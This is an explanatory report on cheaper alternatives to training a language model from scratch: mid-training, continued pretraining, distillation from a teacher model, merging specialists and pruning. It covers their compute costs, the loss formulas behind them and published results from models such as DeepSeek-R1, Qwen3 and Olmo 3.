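# Distillation, continued pretraining and mid-training as alternatives to training a model from scratch

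## What does training a model from scratch involve, and which ways around it exist?

A large language model is a program that predicts what text comes next. It computes each prediction from the text so far, using billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers. A developer that trains from scratch starts with random weights, which produce gibberish, and adjusts them over trillions of pieces of text until the predictions become good. This occupies hundreds or thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, so developers also look for ways to improve a model they already have or to copy abilities from a stronger one.

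Text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss measures how far off it was. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". It takes the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" after the first three words and computes the negative natural logarithm, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 3.0 for one twentieth. The loss is the average of these values over all tokens.

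After each batch of text, the training program calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves it slightly. The learning rate sets the size of this step. Developers usually lower the rate toward the end of training, because large steps make faster progress early on and small ones let the weights settle. The program also periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to protect the run against crashes. Most alternatives to training from scratch also depend on checkpoints, since anyone who has one can resume training from it with different data or settings.

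### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, is one of the few developers to have published a timetable of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million.

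| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Time for Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web text and academic papers | A base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant | About 44.5 days |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens of selected math, code and question-answering data, in each of two parallel runs | A base model with stronger skills in those areas | About 1.5 days |
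| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | A base model that handles inputs of up to 65,000 tokens | About 1 day |
| Post-training | Worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, tasks with checkable solutions | A model that reasons step by step and answers requests | About 9 days |

The first three stages all train the model to predict the next token, but they use different data and learning rates. Post-training changes the objective. The model first imitates worked examples (fine-tuning), then learns to favor the better of two answers, and finally attempts problems and receives a reward when a checker accepts its solution (reinforcement learning). Raschka summarizes the difference by saying that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

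Post-training can take longer than nine days. After the 56 days, the Olmo team continued reinforcement learning and got a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. The nine days also include several runs of each post-training stage with different settings, whereas the team had the resources for only one pretraining run.

### How much computing a run takes

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a rule of thumb:

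training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each weight contributed to the error takes about four more. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which only a fraction of the weights are used for any given token, and for these the rule counts only the active parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, applies the rule in this form and describes the result as an estimate, not a measured total.

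The main argument for shortcuts is that they can take much less compute than training from scratch. At roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the same model on one further trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifteenth as much. If the developer's cluster needs 90 days for the first run, it finishes the second in six.

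By the same rule, Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens needed about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 30 percent of what its chips could have done at their theoretical peak over those 44.5 days. At that efficiency, the hypothetical run would need about 3,900 H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 55 times as much as the hypothetical run. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

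The rule is less accurate for estimating how many days training will take outside pretraining. It leaves out the extra operations that very long documents require. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating text, which uses less of the chips' capacity, so a given number of FLOP takes longer.

### How long runs last, and why they stop where they do

Published training times vary with the size of the model and of the cluster. *TuringLLM* (2026) reports that the main pretraining of a small model, with about 2 billion active parameters, took about 22 days on 512 chips. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes one of the larger open training runs, which began in August 2026. The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and the plan is to pretrain it on 18 trillion tokens over about three months.

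Epoch AI found that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds, and by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 for frontier language models, based on a sample of 38. There is an economic reason to expect this trend to end.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, treat the length of a training run as a choice of when to start. A lab wants a model by a fixed date T and picks a starting date S. Let H(S) be the computing power a dollar buys on the starting date, growing at a continuous rate g per year. By the deadline, the run has used H(S) × (T − S) of compute per dollar. Starting later raises the first factor and shrinks the second, and the product is largest when T − S = 1/g. A run longer than 1/g years therefore gets less compute per dollar than one that starts 1/g years before the same deadline, on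 better chips.

With g = 0.281, the estimate for chips alone, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. But a lab that waits can also use better algorithms, and adding the growth rate of 0.541 for algorithms shortens the best length to 1.2 years. Adding the growth of training budgets as well shortens it to 6.5 months. In May 2026, Epoch added a case in which the lab keeps buying new chips during the run as money comes in, and the best length in that case is 10.2 months.

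Epoch AI's later estimate uses faster software progress, at threefold a year, and chips that improve 1.35-fold a year. As continuous rates, these sum to 1.40, so the best run lasts 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At the measured trend, frontier runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The formula is sensitive to the pace of research. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best run would last under five months.

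It is less clear how far to trust this. A forum post, *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, finds that the lengths of past runs are consistent with all of the theory's upper bounds except the shortest, but that the data do not support its model of how researchers choose those lengths. Sevilla and colleagues themselves exclude the common case of labs that rent a small part of a large cloud. Such labs have every reason to wait and then train briefly on many more chips. The ceiling of roughly nine months is therefore a reasonable guide to what developers will tolerate, though the theory of their motives behind it may be wrong.

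Sevilla and colleagues assume that a lab can swap its chips during a run but more or less fixes its training recipe at the start. That is why software progress shortens the optimal run so much in their theory. This premise matters for the shortcuts, because developers would lose less by starting early if they could fit new methods into a partly or fully trained model.

### The ways around a fresh run

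In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs may be text the teacher generated or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token. The student can be an existing model or one with random weights. In the second case the developer is still training from scratch, though distillation can make the run cheaper. Either way, the teacher must already have the ability the student is meant to learn.

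Conversion replaces part of a trained model's design, such as the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and then briefly trains the altered model so that it works again. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) includes a small conversion of this kind. After mid-training, the team tried removing the component that encodes each token's position, because that component makes it harder for a model to handle texts longer than those it trained on. In the same phase, the team also trained the model on 100 billion tokens of long documents.

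Model growth builds a larger model by copying or extending the weights of a smaller trained one, then trains the result further. How much this saves depends on how much further training the larger model needs. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that started from the compatible weights of its predecessor and was then trained on about 12 trillion tokens. This was not strictly training from scratch, because some of its weights were already trained, but it still needed as much data as training from scratch would.

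Continued pretraining gives a model that has finished pretraining more next-token training, usually on new data, such as text from another language, a profession or a more recent year. The amount of training varies widely. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a total of 1.27 trillion further tokens. Most were a broad mixture of English and Indian languages, followed by about 195 billion tokens of higher quality and 100 billion of long documents. The total is more than twelve times the length of one of Olmo 3's mid-training runs.

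Mid-training, shown in the table above, comes between pretraining and post-training. A developer can use it to avoid training from scratch by keeping the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and repeating only the later stages with better data. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that mid-training yields steeper gains than pretraining with less data and compute. They distinguish it from continued pretraining by intent. Mid-training is a planned step that continues the original learning-rate schedule and keeps some of the original data, whereas continued pretraining may do neither and so risks erasing the model's general abilities.

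The term "mid-training" has no agreed definition, though. Tu and colleagues found that phi-3.5's developers used it for adding multilingual and long-document data, Yi-Lightning's for a transition with controlled shifts in the data, and OLMo 2's for combining a falling learning rate with a chosen data mixture. Newer reports are no more consistent. Olmo 3 lists long-context extension as a separate stage, while *Olmo Hybrid* includes it in mid-training. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), "mid-training" means training on instructions paired with responses and computing the loss only on the responses, as is usual for fine-tuning in post-training. The Solar team trained for a trillion tokens on a more strictly filtered version of its corpus and called the stage "Intensive Pre-training", though many others would call it mid-training.

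Mid-training here means any stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected, higher-quality data, usually with a falling learning rate, whatever its developers call it. It includes long-context extension. Continued pretraining means giving a pretrained model more next-token training that was not in its original training plan.

### What skipping a run can save

The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of what its developer spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They used earlier figures from their employer, Epoch AI, for OpenAI, and stock-market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

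| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. The estimates are very uncertain, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent if its video models are excluded. The figures also measure spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic operations than of the spending.

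Newer disclosures support the same conclusion but don't give this breakdown. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. OpenAI's share may have changed since 2024, given how much its compute budget has grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts that budget at about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

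These shares limit how much a developer can save by skipping the final run. If OpenAI had skipped its final runs in 2024, it could have spent about 11 percent more on everything else, and MiniMax could have spent about 29 percent more. These figures overstate the savings because Denain and Wu count post-training as part of the final run, and a model made by a shortcut still needs post-training. The developer would also still need experiments, many of which are small training runs from scratch. For example, the Marin team trained a series of smaller models to predict its large model's loss before launching the large one.

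A three-month training run may use only a tenth of the research budget but still delay every improvement that depends on it by three months. Forecasts of how fast AI could improve AI depend on that delay and on how often leading developers start again from scratch. The value of each shortcut therefore depends on how much of the delay it removes and what is lost in the process. The worked example, which takes six days instead of ninety, shows roughly how much time a shortcut can save. Losses can occur because a student model fails to learn something its teacher had learned, or because a model forgets old material while learning new material.

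## How does distillation copy one model's abilities into another?

Distillation began as a way to make accurate models practical to use. The easiest way to improve a system's accuracy was to train many neural networks and average their predictions, but running all of them for every user took too much computation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that one small network could learn to imitate a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) then developed a more general version of the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called it distillation.

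A trained network is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and a second network can learn that rule from examples of the first one's outputs. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) argues that people tend to equate what a network has learned with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different size could have the same knowledge.

### Soft targets and temperature

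In ordinary training, the text supplies only the correct token at each position. In distillation, a teacher model supplies a probability for every token, and the probabilities of the wrong tokens also contain information. Hinton and colleagues, who call the teacher's probabilities soft targets, give the example of an image classifier given a picture of a BMW. It has only a tiny chance of mistaking the car for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. A student model trained on these probabilities learns something about which things resemble each other.

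A well-trained teacher is often so confident that the probabilities of the wrong answers are close to zero and hardly affect the loss. The remedy is to flatten them. A network first computes a raw score z for each possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together. The teacher and student use the same raised temperature during distillation, and the student uses a temperature of 1 after training.

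Suppose the text so far is "I really like" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The student already gives "chocolate" a high probability but still gives the other two tokens equal probabilities.

| Next token | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's score | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 6 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 2 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
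| coffee | 4 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.212 |
| concrete | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.212 |

If the training text continues with "chocolate", the ordinary loss is −ln 0.787, or 0.24. Reducing this loss raises the score of "chocolate" and lowers the scores of "coffee" and "concrete" by equal amounts, so the student still gives those two words the same probability. At T = 2, the student gives each of them 0.212, which is lower than the teacher's probability for "coffee" and much higher than its probability for "concrete". Training the student on the same sentence to match the teacher therefore raises the score of "coffee" and lowers the score of "concrete".

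The full loss combines both sources of information:

loss = (1 − λ) × H(correct token, student at T = 1) + λ × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p is the target and q the student's probabilities. λ sets the weight of the teacher's term, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving that term most of the weight. The teacher's term is also multiplied by T² because a higher temperature shrinks its updates by roughly that factor. In the example, the teacher's term has a cross-entropy of 0.846, which would fall to its minimum of 0.714 if the student matched the teacher exactly. With λ = 0.9, the total loss is 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 4 × 0.846, or 3.07.

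In an experiment on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that a small network made 146 errors on the test set after ordinary training, but only 74 when trained to match a larger network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The larger network made 67. They then trained the small network to match the larger one without using any images of 3s. It still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set, after they adjusted a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the larger network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

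### Training on text the teacher wrote

The simplest form of distillation fine-tunes the student on answers the teacher wrote. This avoids having to store, at each position in the text, a probability for every token in a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens or more. It also works for a developer without access to the teacher's weights, who may see only its text. Each token in the teacher's answers is a random draw from its probabilities, so with enough text the student receives the same information as it would from soft targets, though with more noise.

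The best-known case comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and six smaller models that learned from its text. The smaller models' training set had 804,745 samples, averaging about 5,400 tokens each. For roughly 600,000 of them, an intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each problem, mostly in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions, and came partly from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model. DeepSeek also needed this dataset for one stage of R1's own training.

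The students were six existing open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, four from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. Each was trained on the data for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterward. Training the 32-billion-parameter student took an estimated 2 × 10²¹ FLOP or so, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. That is 1/500 of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3, a model of the same size. At the same efficiency, Olmo 3's cluster could have done the training in about two hours.

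AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, was the main test. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the 2024 problems on a single attempt.

| Student | Solved on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7B | 55.5% |
| Llama, 8B | 50.4% |
| Qwen, 14B | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 32B | 72.6% |
| Llama, 70B | 70.0% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse than a Qwen student less than half its size, so the result depends on the student's earlier training as well as its size. GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model that did not reason at length, solved 9.3 percent of the problems.

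DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could match a distilled one without learning from a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. That model solved 47.0 percent of the AIME problems, while the distilled model solved 72.6 percent. It also did worse on every other test in the comparison, including LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where it scored 40.2 and the distilled model scored 57.2.

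The comparison leaves out the compute used to make the teacher. The reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that produced R1 and its experimental predecessor took about 142,000 chip-hours, while creating the dataset took 5,000. A developer who wanted only one small model would have needed all of that compute to make it, but DeepSeek could spread it over six students, and other developers could reuse the published models for free.

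### Letting the student write

Training on the teacher's text has a weakness that grows with the length of the answer. During training, the student only continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its own mistakes. If one token in a thousand is a mistake the teacher would never make, the student has less than a one percent chance of writing a 5,000-token answer without any such mistakes. After the first one, it is in a situation its training did not cover, so further mistakes are more likely, and it has not been trained to recover from them.

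Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, because the model practices on answers it wrote itself. But it typically gets one reward for the whole answer, and the reward doesn't show which of 5,000 tokens caused the failure. On-policy distillation combines the student's own text with detailed feedback from a teacher. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing its next action, and "on-policy" means that the training data come from the model in training. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an American AI company, sets out the procedure:

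1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer, or the beginning of one.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. This takes a single pass, because the teacher writes nothing itself.
3. For each token, the training program takes the logarithm of the student's probability and subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights so that tokens with a high result become less likely and tokens with a negative result become more likely. The altered student then writes new answers.

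In the three-token example, a student that wrote "concrete" would get ln 0.107 − ln 0.002, or 3.89 with unrounded probabilities. For "chocolate" or "coffee" it would get −0.11. The average over everything the student might write is called the reverse KL divergence:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ qᵢ × (ln qᵢ − ln pᵢ)

Here q stands for the student's probabilities and p for the teacher's. The value is 0.32 in the example, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

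Forward and reverse KL divergence differ in whose probabilities weight the comparison between student and teacher. Training on the teacher's text minimizes the forward version, which uses the teacher's probabilities and so penalizes the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. The reverse version uses the student's probabilities and penalizes it for writing what the teacher would not. A student trained this way can therefore do well by learning one good way to answer, which suits a model too small to learn them all.

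The reverse version can only correct or encourage tokens that the student writes, so a student that never attempts the right approach gets no help in finding it. Developers usually deal with this by first fine-tuning the student on some of the teacher's text.

One of Thinking Machines Lab's examples shows how precise the feedback can be. The student model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer was zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The final answer got no penalty because it followed predictably from what came before. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked the entire response wrong.

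### What on-policy distillation costs

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways to improve a model at mathematics and programming. The model has 8 billion parameters and had already trained on a teacher's outputs.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not reported |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
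| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation got higher scores using a tenth of the chip time. On a thousand chips, it would take about two hours instead of eighteen. The Qwen team used distillation for all its smaller models, so it didn't have to put each one through the flagship's four-stage post-training.

The report also concludes that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve, whereas reinforcement learning did not. Its evidence is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, which rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent on AIME 2025. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so each gain is one more problem. The evidence for the savings in chip time is much stronger.

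Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the saving with a similar student. Its model reached 60 percent on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 of a teacher's answers. By extrapolation, it would have needed about 2 million answers to reach 70 percent. On-policy distillation brought the model to 70 percent in about 150 steps, with 9 to 30 times less compute. The saving is 9 times if the teacher's answers already exist and 30 times if the developer has to generate them. Both figures depend on the estimate of 2 million answers, which nobody tested.

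In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps. It could also learn from shorter answers and smaller batches, so distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning had. The student roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024 even when it trained on a single mathematics problem, writing 5,120 answers and learning from the teacher's scores.

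Thinking Machines Lab attributes the gap to reinforcement learning spending most of its compute on search, in which the model tries many approaches to find out which ones work. A student can skip the search and learn only the approach that worked. Distillation therefore saves compute for every model after the first, but somebody must still do the search once.

### Merging several specialists into one model

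In 2026, several developers used on-policy distillation to combine their own models. A model that trains on many kinds of task at once may get worse at some of them. For example, the Qwen team's 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.8 on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Two further stages made it a better general assistant but lowered its AIME score to 81.4 and its LiveCodeBench score from 68.4 to 65.7. The team accepted the lower scores in exchange for a more versatile model.

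The alternative is to train a separate specialist for each field and then distill all of them into one student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with this method. Each specialist went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own field. More than ten of them then taught a single student, which wrote its own answers throughout. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from the different teachers:

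loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

Developers often send each prompt to one teacher, so that a mathematics specialist scores only mathematics. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes doing this with twelve specialists, in fields that range from code and web search to safety and knowing when not to answer. The Solar team used no other reward in this stage because they reasoned that each specialist's probabilities already reflected the rewards it had learned from. *Motif 3* (2026), which merges seven specialists, also switches off the automatic grading of answers.

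This approach also saves time. Separate teams can train specialists in parallel and test each one before the merger, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes about its two experts, one for agent tasks and one for helpfulness and safety. Hinton and colleagues proposed something similar in 2015 for Google's main image classifier, which had taken about six months to train. Training a whole group of such models would have taken years, so they suggested starting specialists from the general model's weights, which would let them train quickly and in parallel.

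Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. The procedure described above compares only the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the token the student wrote. In the three-token example, this gives −0.11 about eight times out of nine and 3.89 the rest of the time, although the true average is 0.32. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this noise often makes training unstable, and its team compared the probabilities of all tokens instead.

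Storing all of a teacher's probabilities takes a lot of space. At two bytes per value, the probabilities of 100,000 possible tokens at each position of a 5,000-token answer take up a gigabyte. DeepSeek instead stored only the values that enter the teacher's final layer, a much shorter list from which the training program can recompute the probabilities when needed. It also sorted the training examples by teacher, so that it loaded each teacher's final layer only once per batch.

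*Solar Open 2* and *Beam* also compare all tokens. The Motif team had the software to do so but scored only the chosen token. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) tested a compromise, comparing only the student's several most likely tokens. The student was a document-reading model with 0.8 billion parameters, and each teacher had 4 billion. The compromise worked better overall than scoring only the token the student wrote. The OvisOCR3 team suggests that the extra detail may matter more for such a small student.

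A merger can also damage abilities that none of the specialists covers. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA addressed this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by adding an earlier checkpoint of the student as another teacher. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes post-training organized around the merger, with repeated rounds of distillation. The successor's report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a two-stage merger for the Super model, run on 128 of NVIDIA's GB200 server nodes. One mixture assigns 90 percent of the training to four specialists and 10 percent to what the report calls a self-anchor. NVIDIA skipped the merger for the Lightning model.

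Specialists trained from the same base model have similar weights, so a developer can merge them by averaging those weights, with no further training. This simpler option may do nearly as well as on-policy distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which averaging recovered most of the gains from on-policy distillation with several teachers, and well-tuned distillation on fixed data matched the on-policy method. *Branch and Consolidate* describes averaging as less reliable for large language models and uses it only to give the student a better start. The case for on-policy distillation is therefore weaker for combining specialists than in the Qwen3 experiment, where the alternative was reinforcement learning.

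Even so, on-policy distillation spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues write that the developers of the Chinese models MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 are among those who have reported using it.

### Pruning followed by distillation

All these methods need a student that can already produce sensible text. A developer with a large model can make one by pruning, which means removing parts from a copy of the model. Pruning damages the copy, and distillation then repairs it, with the original model as the teacher. The student starts with many of the teacher's weights, so it has much less to learn than a network with random weights.

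NVIDIA developed this approach under the name Minitron. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) used it to shrink a model with 12 billion parameters until it could handle inputs of 128,000 tokens on a single mid-range chip. To decide which layers to cut, the team removed each one in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. It then deleted the layer whose removal changed the output least and repeated the test on the remaining layers. This requires only running the model, whereas methods that calculate each weight's effect on the loss are impractical for large models. Cutting units called heads out of the model's Mamba layers, which process long text more efficiently than the usual design, caused severe losses in accuracy.

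NVIDIA made an earlier model in the line, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, by removing half the layers of a model with 8 billion parameters and training the remaining layers by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. Training a model from scratch on the 15 trillion tokens of the earlier worked example would take 160 times as much text. The reduction in compute is somewhat smaller, because the teacher has to process every token too. This adds about 2 × 8 billion operations per token to the student's 6 × 4 billion, an increase of two-thirds.

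However, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested this model after some additional fine-tuning and found that distillation on that scale had not restored the original's ability to reason. The paper treats this as only suggestive evidence, since the model differs in several ways from those in its controlled experiments. A pruned model may need carefully chosen data and several further stages of training, as well as a large number of tokens.

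A developer that wants several sizes of a model must normally prune and distill each one separately. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025), a later NVIDIA project, is designed to avoid this with a "many-in-one" model, whose weights contain smaller models that a user can extract.

### What each variant needs from the teacher

| Variant | What the developer needs | Cost relative to the alternative |
|---|---|---|
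| Soft targets | The teacher's probabilities for all tokens, or for the most likely ones | Ordinary training plus one teacher pass over the same data |
| Teacher's text | Text only | For a 32B student, about 1/500 of the compute for pretraining a model of that size, not counting the cost of writing the text |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probability for each token the student writes | About 1/10 of the chip time of reinforcement learning for Qwen3-8B |
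| Several specialist teachers | Probabilities from every specialist, and usually their weights | Replaces mixed reinforcement learning, but each specialist needs its own training first |
| Pruning and distillation | The teacher's weights | About 94 billion tokens for a 4B model, compared with trillions for pretraining |

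## What can a student model get from its teacher, and what can it not?

Distillation saves the most compute when a trained teacher already exists. A developer that must first train a teacher might do better to spend that compute on the student instead. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues worked out when each choice is better. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text.

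### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

In one set of experiments, six teachers of different sizes each taught students of many sizes. In another, the students stayed the same while the teachers' size and amount of training varied. The students' loss depended only on the teacher's probabilities, not on the true next token. A temperature of 1 produced the best students, whereas Hinton and colleagues had used 20 for handwritten digits.

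The work builds on a formula that predicts a model's loss after ordinary pretraining:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest shrinks as the model and its data grow. For a student that learns from a teacher with loss L_T, Busbridge and colleagues fitted a longer formula:

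student loss = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N^α′ + B / D^β′)^γ′

L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters, apart from N and D, are positive constants. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 percent, even for models stronger than those used to fit it.

The first term is the teacher's own loss, and the rest measures how imperfectly the student copies the teacher. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the rest, since both factors containing L_T grow as L_T falls. Beyond some point the increase is larger than the decrease, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which is known as the capacity gap. The experiments suggest the same cause, because the KL divergence between student and teacher always grew as the teacher improved.

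The turning point depends on how L_T compares with L₀, so a student that is larger or trains on more data can make use of a better teacher. An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), looked for a rule giving the best teacher size for a student of a given size. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only through its loss. A small teacher trained long enough to reach the same loss as a large one works just as well and takes less compute to run.

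### Who pays for the teacher

Whether distillation beats ordinary pretraining depends on which compute the developer counts. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters learns from 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 30 billion parameters and trained on 5 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for running the teacher, training the student takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, running the teacher on the student's tokens takes 6 × 10²², and training the teacher takes 9 × 10²³.

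| Costs counted | Total FLOP | Ordinary training the student could get for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.8 × 10²² | 1 trillion tokens |
| Also running the teacher | 1.08 × 10²³ | 2.25 trillion tokens |
| Also training the teacher | 1.01 × 10²⁴ | 21 trillion tokens |

Distillation has to beat ordinary training on 2.25 trillion tokens if the teacher already exists, but on 21 trillion if the teacher has to be trained first. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the teacher's training and made only one student, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained ordinarily with all the compute.

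If ten such students share one teacher, each one's share of the total compute is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a student on roughly 4 trillion tokens without distillation. Distillation may be worthwhile in that case, or if the developer also sells access to the teacher.

Even when the teacher required no extra compute, ordinary training always caught up with distillation given enough tokens or compute, because it can reach the best solution a model of that size allows. Distillation can reach that solution only with the ideal teacher. For larger students, ordinary training needs more tokens or compute to catch up.

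These results apply to pretraining, where a student can learn from ordinary text instead of a teacher. For learning to reason, the alternative to distillation is reinforcement learning, which took ten times as much chip time in the Qwen3 comparison. But a developer that wants a better base model than any that exists has no teacher to copy and would have to train one. According to this law, it should use that compute to train the model it wants directly.

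### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Some of the student models that Busbridge and colleagues trained reached a lower loss than their teachers, a result known as weak-to-strong generalization. The paper's formula always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, because its second term is always positive, so it can't be used to estimate how large such gains can be. The formula also assumes that a student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher's loss exactly. Such a student would copy the teacher's mistakes too. A student probably beats its teacher by copying imperfectly, learning the regular patterns in the teacher's outputs and missing some of the errors.

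A weak teacher may be enough to show a large, pretrained student which task to do. The student can then draw on knowledge the teacher lacks. This extra ability comes from the student's own pretraining data, so it depends on pretraining that someone has already paid for.

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs. Doing this without any further help achieves nothing on average. If p(x) is the probability the model gives to an answer x, training on x moves the weights in the direction of the gradient of ln p(x). Averaged over answers the model draws from its own probabilities, that gradient is exactly zero:

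Σ p(x) × ∇ ln p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The updates cancel out because the probabilities sum to 1. To improve, the model has to train on better answers than it would normally give. The developer can get these by letting it reason for longer, giving it a reference document that it won't have later, or throwing away the bad answers.

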